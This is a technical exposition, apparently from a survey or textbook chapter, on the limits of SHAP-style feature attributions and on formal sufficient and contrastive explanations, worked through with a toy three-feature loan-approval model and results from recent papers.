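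Integrated Gradients uses a single baseline input, so the average is just g at the baseline income. The score therefore combines g's value at this applicant's income with its average value over the baseline. It doesn't show whether g rises or falls at the applicant's income.

Suppose incomes in the baseline run evenly from 0 to 100 thousand dollars, and the applicant earns 50 thousand. In one model, the points for income stay at 0 up to 40 thousand, rise steadily to 100 at 60 thousand, then fall steadily to 0 at 80 thousand and stay there. In the second model, they rise from 0 at 20 thousand to 100 at 40 thousand and fall back to 0 at 60 thousand. Both models give the applicant 50 points for income, and both give an average of 20 points over the baseline, so SHAP scores her income at 30 in each. Integrated Gradients with a baseline income of 0 scores it at 50 in each. But if she gets a raise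 of 10 thousand, the first model gives her 100 points for income and the second gives her none.

Few lenders would want a model that counts a high income against an applicant, but a hump would be quite normal in a model of drug doses or blood pressure.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues extend this kind of example to every way of reading the scores. In their hypothesis test, let H0 be that the output falls as income grows near the applicant's own income, and H1 that the output rises. A test is any rule, possibly random, that uses the scores to choose H0 or H1. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering correctly across all models that fit H1, and its specificity is the same probability for models that fit H0.

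A user who ignores the scores and answers H1 with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. These add up to 1. The theorem states that, under two assumptions, no test that relies on complete and linear scores can do better:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The two income models show why. Their scores are identical, so any test must answer "rises" with the same probability p for both. The test is therefore correct with probability p for the first model and 1 − p for the second. Its worst-case probabilities of being correct over all models can be no higher than these, so their sum is at most 1.

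For other pairs of behaviours, the construction starts with two functions, one for each behaviour inside the chosen neighbourhood of the input. It extends both functions outside the neighbourhood in straight segments, then raises or lowers those segments until the two scores match. One behaviour could be flat and the other steep, which explains the earlier warning about scores close to zero.

The theorem assumes both a baseline that reaches outside the neighbourhood and a rich class of models because this construction depends on them. If every baseline income lay between 40 and 60 thousand, the model's behaviour near the applicant would determine the average.

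The theorem rules out a guarantee for all models in such a class. It doesn't show how often scores mislead in ordinary use, because trained models might rarely resemble the constructed ones. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets, in which SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing when used to answer questions about how a model would behave. These experiments are good evidence that the problem extends beyond models designed for a proof, though the paper was first posted in 2022 and doesn't give a failure rate for any current system.

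Günther and colleagues ask how much an explanation narrows down the models that could have produced it. They take all the models in some class that make the same prediction for the applicant and keep only those that also yield the same explanation. The explanation counts as informative if the remaining set has a lower Rademacher complexity (a measure of how well a set of functions can fit random labels) than the original set. They prove that SHAP scores are uninformative if all we know about the model is that it is a decision tree, but informative if we also know that the tree is shallow.

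They conclude that current explanations of single decisions are meaningless unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is valid in a region around the input. "Meaningless" is too strong, since even an uninformative explanation can exclude some models, and developers usually know more about a model than its general type. An applicant with a refusal notice lacks that knowledge, so the conclusion applies much more strongly to her than to the lender's staff.

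### What escapes the theorem

If g is a straight line with slope w, the score is w times the gap between the applicant's income and the average income. Dividing the score by the gap gives w, which determines the effect of an income change of any size. The theorem therefore does not apply to linear models, as long as the applicant's income differs from the average.

The gradient, the slope at the input, avoids this problem for very small changes. At 50 thousand dollars, the slope is 5 points per thousand in the first income model and −5 in the second, so the gradient distinguishes the two. It is less useful for large changes. In the first model, a raise to 80 thousand would lower the applicant's score from 50 points to 0, even though the slope at 50 thousand is positive.

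The theorem does not apply to rerunning the model, which shows directly what a raise of 10 thousand dollars would do. Checking every raise up to 10 thousand is harder, because the output could dip between the points tested. If we know that the output never changes by more than 5 points per thousand dollars, we can test the model at every thousand, and the output at any income in between will be within 2.5 points of the output at the nearest tested income. Without such a limit, a guarantee over the whole range requires a verifier.

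### Misranking in yes/no models

The theorem does not cover the loan rule, since a yes/no fact has no nearby values over which the output could rise or fall. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) study such models in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* and judge the scores by a different standard. They call a feature relevant to a decision if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, meaning one that stops being sufficient if you drop any feature from it. An irrelevant feature is never needed to keep or reverse the decision.

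One of their examples is the loan rule in another notation, applied to the applicant (0,0,1), whom the lender refuses. Her low income is enough for the refusal by itself, so her debts and credit history are irrelevant. With the same evenly spread baseline as before, the SHAP scores are −5/12 for income, −1/24 for debt and +1/12 for credit history. Income correctly has the largest score in magnitude, but a lender that listed every feature with a negative score as a reason for refusal would include her debts, the same misleading reason as in the earlier example.

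In another example, an irrelevant feature gets the highest score. Suppose an insurer's system flags a claim when the claim is large and exactly one of three documents is missing. It does not flag a large claim with all three documents, and the documents guarantee this whatever the claim's size. Yet the size scores about +0.17 and each document about −0.12, so a reader who goes by the largest score would focus on the irrelevant feature.

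The opposite mistake, a score of 0 for a feature that fixes the output, is also possible. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two yes/no features. If the first is yes, the output is 1. If the first is no, the output is 1.5 when the second is yes and −0.5 when it is no. When both are yes, the first feature alone fixes the output, but it scores 0 because its credits in the two possible orders are +1/4 and −1/4, which average to 0. The second feature gets the whole score of 1/4. The paper also gives a model with continuous features that has the same fault. Its output is continuous and can change only at a limited rate, so the problem is not confined to yes/no models or sudden jumps.

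*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, an earlier paper from 2023, had raised the same concerns about small Boolean functions, which have only yes/no inputs and outputs. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions with misleading scores exist for any number of features above a small minimum, but not that they are common. For the fault in the loan example, where an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score, the number of faulty functions they can guarantee is roughly the square root of the number of all Boolean functions on those features. With four features that is about 250 out of 65,536, and the guaranteed share shrinks as features are added. They call their bounds loose and leave the true frequency for later research.

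Whether the scores in these examples are errors depends on what the reader wants to know. The +1/12 for the refused applicant's credit history is a correct average, because learning that someone has a long history raises the expected approval rate. Létoffé and colleagues count scores as misleading whenever an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score or a relevant one gets zero. That standard is sensible for someone contesting a decision, but relevance has limits too. For the applicant who has all three facts, low debt is relevant because it forms a minimal sufficient reason together with income, yet changing it alone would not change the decision.

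### Replacing the value function

*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025) attributes these faults entirely to SHAP's choice of v and keeps Shapley's formula. It proposes setting v(S) to 1 if the features in S are a sufficient reason and to 0 otherwise. The refused applicant (0,0,1) then gets the correct scores, 1 for income and 0 for the other two features. The approved applicant (1,1,1) gets 2/3 for income and 1/6 for each of the others. Changing v is not enough by itself, however, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) argues that several earlier replacements also have critical limitations.

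Checking whether a set of features is sufficient can take far too long for a complex model. For such models, the program that computes the corrected scores, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of cases and treats a set as sufficient if no sampled case contradicts it. Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's feature rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using an overlap measure from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top features. The average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers.

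They conclude that the two sets of results are essentially uncorrelated, which fairly describes the results for the digits but not for the irises. Disagreement between the rankings also doesn't show which one is wrong. An image has hundreds of pixels, so the sample may contain no image that matches the original on a given set of pixels. That set will then be counted as sufficient only because the sample contains no counterexample.

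### What defenders of SHAP reply

For a given v, Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies completeness and linearity, gives interchangeable features the same score and gives 0 to a feature that never adds anything. SHAP is often defended on this basis, but these properties do not determine which v to use. The observational and interventional versions both use Shapley's formula, with different v, and gave the district different scores. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) found that the game-theoretic setting does not match the proposed uses, and advised caution except in narrow cases with a clear interpretation.

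Another defence of SHAP is based on its results. Létoffé and colleagues quote recent work that concedes SHAP's limitations but cites discoveries in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations of the original SHAP paper by May 2025. They reply that popularity cannot establish rigour. That answers the argument from citations, but the discoveries are better evidence that the scores are useful. If a scientist uses scores to choose what to investigate and an independent experiment confirms the finding, the scores were useful even without a guarantee. An applicant who receives a list of reasons has no such experiment to check them.

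Christoph Molnar, in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, argues that people shouldn't abandon a method just because it misleads in some scenario, and that they should use imperfect methods as long as these do more good than harm. In his experience, different methods usually give a coherent picture of a model, though he admits this is anecdotal. He also shows that plotting SHAP scores against feature values for a linear or additive model reproduces the model's line or curve.

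Molnar's plots are compatible with the theorem. At an income of $50,000, both income models give a SHAP score of 30. At $51,000, the first gives 35 and the second gives 25, so a plot of many people's scores would show which model's output rises with income. A developer can draw that plot, but a customer usually sees only her own scores. Molnar adds that interpretation becomes trickier when features interact, as they do in the loan rule.

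### Estimating scores by sampling

All the scores so far have been exact. Computing them this way requires an average output for every set S, and a model with thirty features has more than a billion such sets. Some restricted families of models have fast exact methods, but for most others a program has to estimate the scores.

A simple way to estimate interventional SHAP scores is to draw a random order and a random baseline applicant. The program switches that person's features to the actual applicant's values one at a time, in that order, and records how much the output changes when feature i switches. The average of m such changes estimates the score of i. If the changes always lie in a range of width R, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the error:

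P( |estimate − score| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp( −2mε² / R² )

To keep the chance of an error of ε or more down to α, it is enough to take

m ≥ R² ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

For the applicant with all three facts, switching a fact can only leave the decision unchanged or turn a refusal into an approval. Each change is therefore 0 or 1, so R is 1. About 18,450 draws are enough to estimate a score to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. Halving the error or doubling R takes four times as many draws. R has to be 2 if a switch can also turn an approval into a refusal. To cover thirty scores at once with the same overall confidence, we have to divide α by thirty, which raises the number of draws from 18,450 to about 35,500.

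Létoffé and colleagues use a sampler by Castro, Gómez and Tejada that also averages over random orders. They set the permitted error to 0.0015 and the chance of exceeding it to 0.015. When R is 1, guaranteeing this with Hoeffding's inequality takes about 1.09 million orders, although bounds that account for how much the changes actually vary can require fewer.

If each estimate could be off by 0.01, we can't be sure which of two features ranks higher when their estimates differ by less than 0.02. Low debt and a long history have exactly equal scores for the applicant with all three facts, so a program that reports her top two features will pick the second one by chance, however many draws it makes.

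The error bound also applies only to one model and one baseline. Retraining the model or using a different set of baseline applicants can shift the scores by more than the sampling error. Even for a fixed model and baseline, the bound applies to the score, not to the effect of changing a feature. If the estimated score for low debt were 0.083, the lender could be 95 per cent confident that the true score lay between 0.073 and 0.093, but the applicant could still take on debt without losing her approval.

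## Explaining one decision with conditions that settle or change it

For the applicant with a high income, low debt and a long credit history, the income and the history are a sufficient reason for the approval. The low debt and the history are a contrastive reason, because losing both would lead to a refusal. Unlike a score, either kind of reason is a definite claim about what the model would do.

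Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, define both kinds in the same notation. Let x be the applicant, f the model and S a set of features. Write (x on S, z elsewhere) for someone who has x's values for the features in S and z's values for all the others. S is a sufficient reason for f(x) if

f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every possible z

and a contrastive reason if

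f(z on S, x elsewhere) ≠ f(x) for at least one possible z.

A sufficient reason covers everyone who shares the values in S, so it reads as a rule, such as "if income is high and debt is low, approve". With numerical features, the rule can be very narrow, for example by fixing income at exactly $52,300. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) widens each fixed value to a set of values, such as any income above $50,000.

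A contrastive reason corresponds to a counterfactual, an alternative input that gets a different output. If we measure distance by the number of features changed, the smallest contrastive reason contains exactly the features that differ in a nearest counterfactual. But a contrastive reason guarantees only that some change to its features would change the output. "Income" can be a contrastive reason for a refusal even if no income below $90,000 would reverse it, so advice also has to include the values the features would need.

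All the features together always form a sufficient reason, which tells nobody anything. The useful reasons are minimal, meaning that they stop being reasons if you drop any feature. With A for high income, B for low debt and C for a long history, the approval of (1,1,1) has four:

| Kind | Minimal reasons | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | {A, B} and {A, C} | High income plus either other fact secures approval |
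| Contrastive | {A} and {B, C} | Losing the income, or both other facts, brings a refusal |

Papers in this field often call sufficient reasons "abductive explanations", as do Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*.

### How each kind determines the other

A hitting set is a set that shares at least one member with every set in a collection. A set that hits both {A} and {B, C} must contain A and at least one of B and C. The minimal such sets are {A, B} and {A, C}, which are the applicant's minimal sufficient reasons. A set that hits both {A, B} and {A, C} must contain either A or both B and C, so the minimal such sets are {A} and {B, C}, which are her minimal contrastive reasons.

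The same is true of any model. S is a sufficient reason exactly when no change to the features outside S can alter the output, so every contrastive reason must include a feature from S. Likewise, T is a contrastive reason exactly when the features outside T are not enough to settle the output, so every sufficient reason must include a feature from T. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derived this duality from an older result that relates the minimal conflicts in a contradictory set of logical statements to its minimal repairs.

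A feature therefore appears in some minimal sufficient reason exactly when it appears in some minimal contrastive reason, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes. So an auditor with a complete list of either kind of reason knows every feature relevant to the decision.

The duality also applies to the lender who told a woman three ways to get her loan but left out that she would have been approved if she were a man. Her sex alone is a contrastive reason. Every sufficient reason must share a feature with every contrastive reason, so every sufficient reason for the refusal includes her sex. The lender could hide the discrimination by giving only other contrastive reasons, all of them true, but any true sufficient reason would reveal it. So someone who wants to contest a decision should ask what was enough to produce it, as well as what would have changed it.

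### Finding a reason by deletion

The usual algorithm, which *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) applies to neural networks, starts with all the features and tries to remove them one at a time. At each step, a verifier checks whether any values of this feature and those already removed could change the output. The algorithm removes the feature if the output cannot change and keeps it otherwise.

For the applicant with all three facts, the algorithm might run as follows:

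1. It frees income and fixes the other two facts. A low income would bring a refusal, so income stays.
2. It frees debt and fixes income and credit history. The approval stands either way, so debt goes.
3. It frees credit history as well and fixes only income. The verifier finds (1,0,0), whom the lender refuses, so credit history stays.

The result is {A, C}. If the algorithm had tested credit history before debt, it would have returned {A, B}.

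This procedure queries the verifier once per feature, and it is guaranteed to return a sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped. One pass is enough because freeing more features only gives the output more ways to change. Income was necessary when every other feature was fixed, so it is still necessary at the end.

The algorithm does not guarantee the smallest possible reason. The second lender approves anyone with A and anyone with both B and C, so for (1,1,1) a high income (A) is enough. But if the algorithm tests income first, it drops it, because B and C secure the approval without it, and returns {B, C}. Neither B nor C can be dropped, yet the reason is twice as long as it needs to be. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that choosing a good order is circular, because it requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed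 to establish.

The duality offers a way to find the smallest sufficient reason. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that this reason is a smallest set containing at least one feature from every contrastive reason. Finding such a set is hard in the worst case, but modern solvers can do it in practice, and this is often faster than searching for the reason directly. Contrastive reasons come from running the deletion algorithm in reverse. The program starts with every feature free and tries fixing them one at a time, keeping each one fixed only if the verifier can still find a different output.

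### Advice that says what must stay the same

The lender refuses the applicant (1,0,0) despite her high income. Low debt is a contrastive reason, because the lender approves (1,1,0). Earlier she acted on this reason, lowering her debt by selling the business that earned her income, and the lender refused her again.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, extend a contrastive reason into advice that would have warned her. Their program finds a minimal contrastive reason, here {B}, and an alternative applicant for whom the change works, here (1,1,0). It then runs the deletion algorithm on that applicant's approval, without trying to drop B, and gets {A, B}. The advice is therefore to get her debt down and keep her income high, and her credit history can be anything. The paper proves that there is always a minimal sufficient reason containing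 the changed features, so the program doesn't need to test them again.

They compared this method with three popular programs that return a single counterfactual, on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets. At least half of the method's suggestions changed only one feature. They changed no more features than those from DiCE, the best of the three programs at keeping changes few, in 87 per cent of cases for boosted trees (models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees) and 80 per cent for small neural networks. So the stronger guarantee usually doesn't require the applicant to change more features.

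How much the guarantee covers depends on the model. For boosted trees, the advice left 58 per cent of features free on average. For neural networks, the average was 22 per cent, even after the program looked for a better alternative applicant. About one in eight pieces of advice for neural networks covered only that applicant. The proof also concerns only the model. It doesn't show whether the applicant can follow the advice to keep her income while she reduces her debt.

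### Reasons that hold most of the time

An exact sufficient reason must guarantee the output for every combination of the other features, however rare. If even one combination changes the output, the reason needs at least one more feature, and complex models have many such combinations. In the experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues, the minimal sufficient reasons for the neural networks averaged about 20 features, on datasets that averaged 27. A list of 20 conditions is correct, but few applicants would find it very helpful.

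The common remedy is to accept reasons that occasionally fail. For a threshold δ between 0 and 1, S is a δ-sufficient reason if its local relevance to x is at least δ, meaning that a random applicant who agrees with x on S gets the same decision as x with probability at least δ. Setting δ to 1 gives the exact definition, except that combinations with probability zero are ignored.

For the applicant (1,1,1), with all eight profiles equally likely, fixing {A} preserves the approval with probability 3/4. High income alone is therefore a good enough reason at δ = 0.75, but at δ = 0.8 the explanation must add low debt or a long history. Whoever sets δ decides whether she is told a second fact. The shorter reason also omits that the lender refuses high earners with high debt and no long history, (1,0,0). An applicant who relied on it could run up debts, lose her credit record and be refused.

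Contrastive reasons also have a probabilistic version. If we redraw her income at random and keep her other facts, she loses the approval half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if we redraw her debt and credit history and keep her income. The exact definition treats {A} (income) and {B, C} (debt and credit history) alike, but the probabilities show that redrawing her income is more likely to lose her the loan, if the assumed distribution is right.

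The deletion algorithm also no longer guarantees a minimal reason when it looks for shorter, probabilistic ones. An exact sufficient reason stays sufficient when a feature is added, but a probabilistic reason can become invalid. For example, the approved applicant (1,0,1) has a high income, which alone gives a 3/4 probability of approval. Adding her heavy debts lowers it to 1/2, because approval then depends on her credit history. Since the probability can fall and then rise again as features are added, the algorithm can stop at a set from which no single feature can be removed, even though removing two at once would leave a valid reason. Bassan and colleagues cite a proof that finding a truly minimal probabilistic reason is hard even for decision trees.

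### Combinations that cannot occur

Some of the feature combinations that lengthen exact reasons are impossible, such as an unmarried husband, but a verifier without background knowledge checks them anyway. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) make the verifier ignore any combination that breaks a given list of rules, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". They prove that every minimal sufficient reason then either stays the same or contains a shorter one. Contrastive reasons tend to become longer but more realistic, and the duality between the two kinds of reason still holds.

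Suppose that in our lender's market everyone with a high income has low debt. For (1,1,1), high income is then a sufficient reason by itself, because low debt comes with it. {B, C} is no longer a contrastive reason, because it depended on (1,0,0), a high earner with heavy debts, and the rule excludes such applicants. The applicant (0,0,1) was refused with a low income and heavy debts. A high income alone would reverse that decision without the rule, but under the rule this change produces an applicant who cannot exist. The contrastive reason therefore grows to {A, B}, a high income together with low debt.

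Taking the rule into account makes heavy debts a sufficient reason for refusing applicant (0,0,1), because in this market heavy debts imply a low income. This is the same misleading explanation as before. It is true of everyone in the market, but the lender's formula refuses her because of her income. A creditor who must report the factors actually considered should therefore be wary of reasons that hold only given background knowledge.

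Yu and colleagues extract their rules automatically from a dataset and keep only those with no exceptions in it. The rules were about 99 per cent accurate on held-out data. They also tested the effect of the extracted rules on explanations of a model that predicts income from census data using an ordered list of if-then rules. The smallest sufficient reasons shrank from an average of 7.5 features to 3.7, while the smallest contrastive reasons grew from 1.0 to 1.6. Yu and colleagues also checked whether the features that SHAP scored in favour of a prediction were a sufficient reason for it. These features were sufficient in 49 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the type of model, and in 92 to 95 per cent once the extracted rules excluded impossible combinations.

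These results date from 2022, and they depend on the extracted rules being true. If, as in the earlier example, a lender's files contain nobody of type (1,0,0), the program can learn that high earners always have low debt or a long history. It would then prove that a high income is enough for approval, even though a high earner with neither would be rejected. The program can list the rules that a given reason relies on, so a loan officer can at least check whether they hold beyond the lender's files.

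### Model sizes and running times

Exact reasons are now quick to compute for small models on tabular data. On a laptop, Ignatiev and colleagues found a minimal sufficient reason in 1.5 seconds on average for boosted trees with 50 trees per class. Their extended advice took 2.1 seconds for these models and 0.3 seconds for neural networks with at most 1,121 parameters.

Images are harder because each pixel is a feature. Boumazouza and colleagues speed up the deletion algorithm by freeing many pixels at once. They cannot simply free every pixel that passes the test alone. For the applicant (1,1,1), low debt and a long history each pass alone, but freeing both can lose her the approval. Their program instead uses a fast approximate verifier to calculate an upper limit on the joint effect of freeing a batch, then an exact verifier to free what it can of the remaining pixels. For a convolutional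 network that reads handwritten digits, the average reason contained 114 of the image's 784 pixels and took 34 seconds to find, compared with 160 pixels and 57 seconds for the earlier method VeriX+. On one of the two traffic-sign networks, however, the program was six times faster but the reasons grew from 313 pixels to 333.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) tests networks with up to about 230,000 activations and 17 million parameters. At this size, the verifier often runs out of time before determining whether a pixel is needed. The standard algorithm then keeps the pixel to be safe, so the result is still a sufficient reason but may not be minimal. On small colour photographs, the algorithm took more than seven hours per image and kept an average of 731 pixels, without confirming that any of them were needed.

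De Palma and colleagues propose labelling such pixels "unknown" and leaving them free in later questions, which makes it easier for the verifier to find a change of output. This cut the time to under two hours and found a change of output for 467 of the 733 pixels it kept. Those changes may have involved altering unknown pixels too, so they do not prove that each of the 467 is necessary. The averages come from only three images.

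Both image studies limit how far the free pixels may vary. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, Boumazouza and colleagues let each pixel of a digit change by at most 0.05, and De Palma and colleagues allowed 0.25. A reason of this kind guarantees that the output stays the same under small changes to the other pixels, but not under larger ones. A similar reason for a loan decision would be that the applicant's income settles it as long as her debts stay close to what they are now.

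## Moving between single decisions and the whole model

An auditor could collect a score or a reason for every applicant on file and still not know how the lender's model behaves as a whole. To see what is missing, it helps to write the model as a sum of parts, each of which depends only on the features it names. This is a functional decomposition. With A for high income, B for low debt and C for a long credit history, the loan rule has eight parts:

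f = m₀ + m_A + m_B + m_C + m_AB + m_AC + m_BC + m_ABC

The constant m₀ is the same for everyone. The part m_A depends only on income and is income's main effect. The parts that depend on two or more facts are interactions.

This equation alone does not determine the parts, since we could add 1 to m_A and subtract 1 from m₀. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, settle the choice with partial dependence. The partial dependence of a set S is the average v(S) from interventional SHAP, taken for any values of the features in S. Hiabu and colleagues require that, for every S, the parts naming only features in S add up to v(S). We can then work out the parts from the smallest upwards:

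m₀ = v(∅)

m_A = v(A) − v(∅)

m_AB = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

The same pattern of alternating signs holds for larger sets. A partial dependence plot, a common feature-level explanation, shows v for one feature across all its values. By the second equation, the curve is that feature's main effect plus a constant.

Suppose again that the three facts are independent and each is true of half the baseline. For the applicant who has all three, the parts are:

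| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Constant | 3/8 |
| Income | 3/8 |
| Low debt | 1/8 |
| Long history | 1/8 |
| Income with low debt | 1/8 |
| Income with long history | 1/8 |
| Low debt with long history | −1/8 |
| All three together | −1/8 |

They add up to 1, her approval. Low debt and a long history have a negative interaction because either can stand in for the other. Hiabu and colleagues prove that a SHAP score is the main effect plus an equal share of every interaction the feature takes part in. Her score for income is therefore

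3/8 + 1/2 (1/8 + 1/8) + 1/3 (−1/8) = 11/24

which matches the average over the six orders.

The parts have the same sizes for any other applicant, but each fact the applicant lacks flips the sign of every part that includes it. The eight numbers in the table therefore describe the lender completely. A SHAP score combines several of them in a way that depends on all of an applicant's facts, whereas m_AB is the same for everyone with the same income and debt.

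### When effects cancel

Mixing can make an effect disappear. Hiabu and colleagues give the example

m = x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2

where both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.3. The constant is 0.6, the main effect of x1 is x1 − 0.6, and the interaction is 2·x1·x2 + 0.6. At the point (1, −0.7), the main effect of x1 is 0.4 and the interaction is −0.8. Half of the interaction goes to x1, so its SHAP score is 0.4 − 0.4, or 0.

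A reader would wrongly conclude that x1 made no difference, when moving it to its average of 0 would raise the output from −1.1 to −0.7. The partial dependence plot for x1 also misleads. It is a straight line that rises by 1 per unit of x1, but when x2 is −0.7, the output falls by 0.4 per unit.

Hiabu and colleagues argue that even if a plot of many people's SHAP scores reveals the effect, it does not correct the score this one person received. They also conclude that, when features are correlated, a local explanation has to list all the interactions to be meaningful. Their example supports this for additive scores, but the conclusion is too broad, since a sufficient reason lists no interactions and is still a true statement about the model.

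### What averaging recovers

The usual way to get a model-level ranking from SHAP scores is to average their absolute values over many people. Signed averages can't rank the facts in the loan rule, because each fact's scores average exactly 0 over the eight applicants. The absolute averages are 3/8 for income and 1/8 each for low debt and a long history. These are the sizes of the main effects, so the ranking leaves out the interactions.

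Two models can have the same SHAP summaries and still make different decisions. The second lender approves anyone with a high income and anyone with both low debt and a long history. Its main effects are the same as the first lender's, but its constant is 5/8 and its three pairwise interactions have the opposite signs to the first lender's. Its average absolute SHAP scores are also 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8. For each of the three facts, plotting every applicant's SHAP score against the value of that fact gives identical plots for the two lenders. Yet the lenders disagree about a high earner with heavy debts and no long history, (1,0,0), and about a low earner with low debt and a long history, (0,1,1).

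Averaging or plotting local scores describes a model accurately when it has no interactions between features. Each score is then a main effect, so plotting the scores recovers the feature's whole curve, and averaging them recovers the effect's typical size. This is why Molnar's plots work for additive models. When features interact, two quite different models can produce the same plots.

Hiabu and colleagues suggest averaging the absolute size of each part separately. In bicycle rental data, this shows that whether a day is a working day has no main effect but interacts strongly with the hour. On working days, people rent more bicycles in the morning and fewer around noon and at night. For the first lender, the method gives a size of 1/8 for each of the four interactions, which the SHAP ranking did not show. But it gives the same sizes for the second lender because absolute values discard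 the signs, so an auditor who wants to reconstruct the decisions needs the parts themselves.

Once a model is split into parts, a developer can also remove some of them. Hiabu and colleagues simulated salaries that rose by 1 unit per weekly hour worked, plus 20 units for men. Men worked 40 hours a week on average and women 30. The trained model predicted a gap of about 30 units between men and women, and retraining it without the sex feature left the gap unchanged because sex could be predicted from hours. Removing every part of the original model that involved sex reduced the gap to about 11, close to the 10 that came from hours. This method correctly removes the direct effect of sex only if sex influences hours and the other features, and nothing influences both sex and those features. Hiabu and colleagues admit that the true causal structure is generally unknown.

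### Computing the parts

There is one part for every set of features, so most models have too many parts to compute directly. Boosted trees are easier, because features interact only if they occur in the same small tree. If one tree uses two features and another uses three different ones, a program needs 10 averages instead of 31.

Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, speed this up with FastPD, a program that works in two steps. It first passes the baseline data through each tree and stores how many people would reach each leaf (an end point of the tree) if the tree ignored a given set of features. It then looks up these counts to explain each person's prediction. With 8,000 baseline records and 8,000 predictions to explain, the direct method took almost four hours and FastPD took 1.3 seconds. The test model had only seven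 features and 20 trees, and the amount of computation still grows exponentially with the depth of the trees.

Liu and colleagues also found a fault in path-dependent TreeSHAP, a fast way to compute SHAP scores that the boosting programs XGBoost and LightGBM use. When features are correlated, it can give different scores to two trees that make identical predictions, and collecting more data does not remove the error. An older algorithm for partial dependence relies on the same approximation. They compared that algorithm's estimates of the most important parts with FastPD's on 96 public datasets, and in 33 of them at least one estimate differed by more than 30 per cent. Using FastPD with a random sample of only 100 baseline records caused differences that large in 9 datasets. They recommend computing the parts with 100 records and again with 200 to check that the results agree.

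Like interventional SHAP scores, even exact parts depend on combinations of features that may never occur, so two models that agree on all real applicants can have different parts. For scientists studying the world rather than the formula, Liu and colleagues suggest alternatives that average the model's slopes where there is data.

A report that lists only main effects and pairwise interactions should state how far this shortened model is from the real one, as Liu and colleagues also recommend. For the loan rule, leaving out the three-way interaction shifts every output by 1/8. Approvals become 7/8 or 9/8 and refusals become −1/8 or 1/8, so a reader could still tell approvals from refusals.

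### Choosing how much of the interactions to count

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, show that many familiar methods add up the same kinds of parts in different ways. (Functional ANOVA is the statisticians' name for this family of decompositions.) They ask the user to make four choices:

1. The explanation can concern one output, how much the outputs vary across people, or how well the model predicts.
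2. It can score single features, groups of features or interactions.
3. Absent features can take the values of one baseline input, vary freely, or vary as they do among people who share the fixed features.
4. Interactions can count for nothing, in part or in full.

The fourth choice matters a great deal to the applicant with all three facts:

| Feature | No interactions | Equal shares (SHAP) | All interactions |
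|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 3/8 | 11/24 | 1/2 |
| Low debt | 1/8 | 1/12 | 0 |

The first column shows how much the average approval rate changes if we learn only this fact about her. The last shows how much it changes if we learn this fact after the other two. The last column is therefore the relevant one for an applicant thinking of borrowing more.

Fumagalli and colleagues gave the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" to a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews. The word "but" lowered the rating when considered alone and raised it when its interactions with other words were included, because "but" reverses the effect of "bad". Neither score is wrong, but a reader who doesn't know which one the table reports could draw the opposite conclusion.

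A natural measure for the whole model is the variance of its output, which is 15/64 for the loan rule. If the features are independent, this equals the sum of the variances of the parts. Income's main effect has a variance of 9/64, and each of the other six parts has a variance of 1/64. Income alone therefore accounts for 9/15, or 60 per cent, of the variation in the lender's decisions, and for 80 per cent together with its interactions. For low debt, the figures are 7 and 27 per cent. This is a sound way to average local explanations because squaring each part first stops its positive and negative values from cancelling. If the features are correlated, the variances of the parts no longer add up to the total, so the percentages are no longer simple shares of the variation.

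### Reasons that hold for every applicant

Sufficient and contrastive reasons also have model-level versions. A set S is a strict model-level sufficient reason if it is a sufficient reason for everyone:

f(x on S, z elsewhere) = f(x) for every possible x and z

For the loan rule, S has to contain all three facts. Changing income alone reverses the approval of (1,1,1), changing debt alone reverses the approval of (1,1,0), and changing credit history alone reverses the approval of (1,0,1).

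Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that every model has exactly one minimal reason of this kind, while a single decision can have exponentially many. The model's reason consists of every feature that, when changed alone, alters the output for at least one possible input. No other features are needed, because if changing several features together alters an output, then making the same changes one at a time must alter it at some step. The feature changed at that step alters the output by itself for some possible input, so it already belongs to the reason.

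This makes the strict reason a good test for a forbidden feature. If sex is outside the set, changing it alone cannot alter the decision for any applicant, however unusual. The proof does not cover other features that reveal an applicant's sex, such as the hours in the salary example.

A strict model-level contrastive reason is a set of features whose values can be changed to reverse any applicant's decision. For the loan rule, income and debt form one such set, and income and credit history form another. Income alone is not enough, because an applicant with heavy debts and no long credit history is rejected whatever her income.

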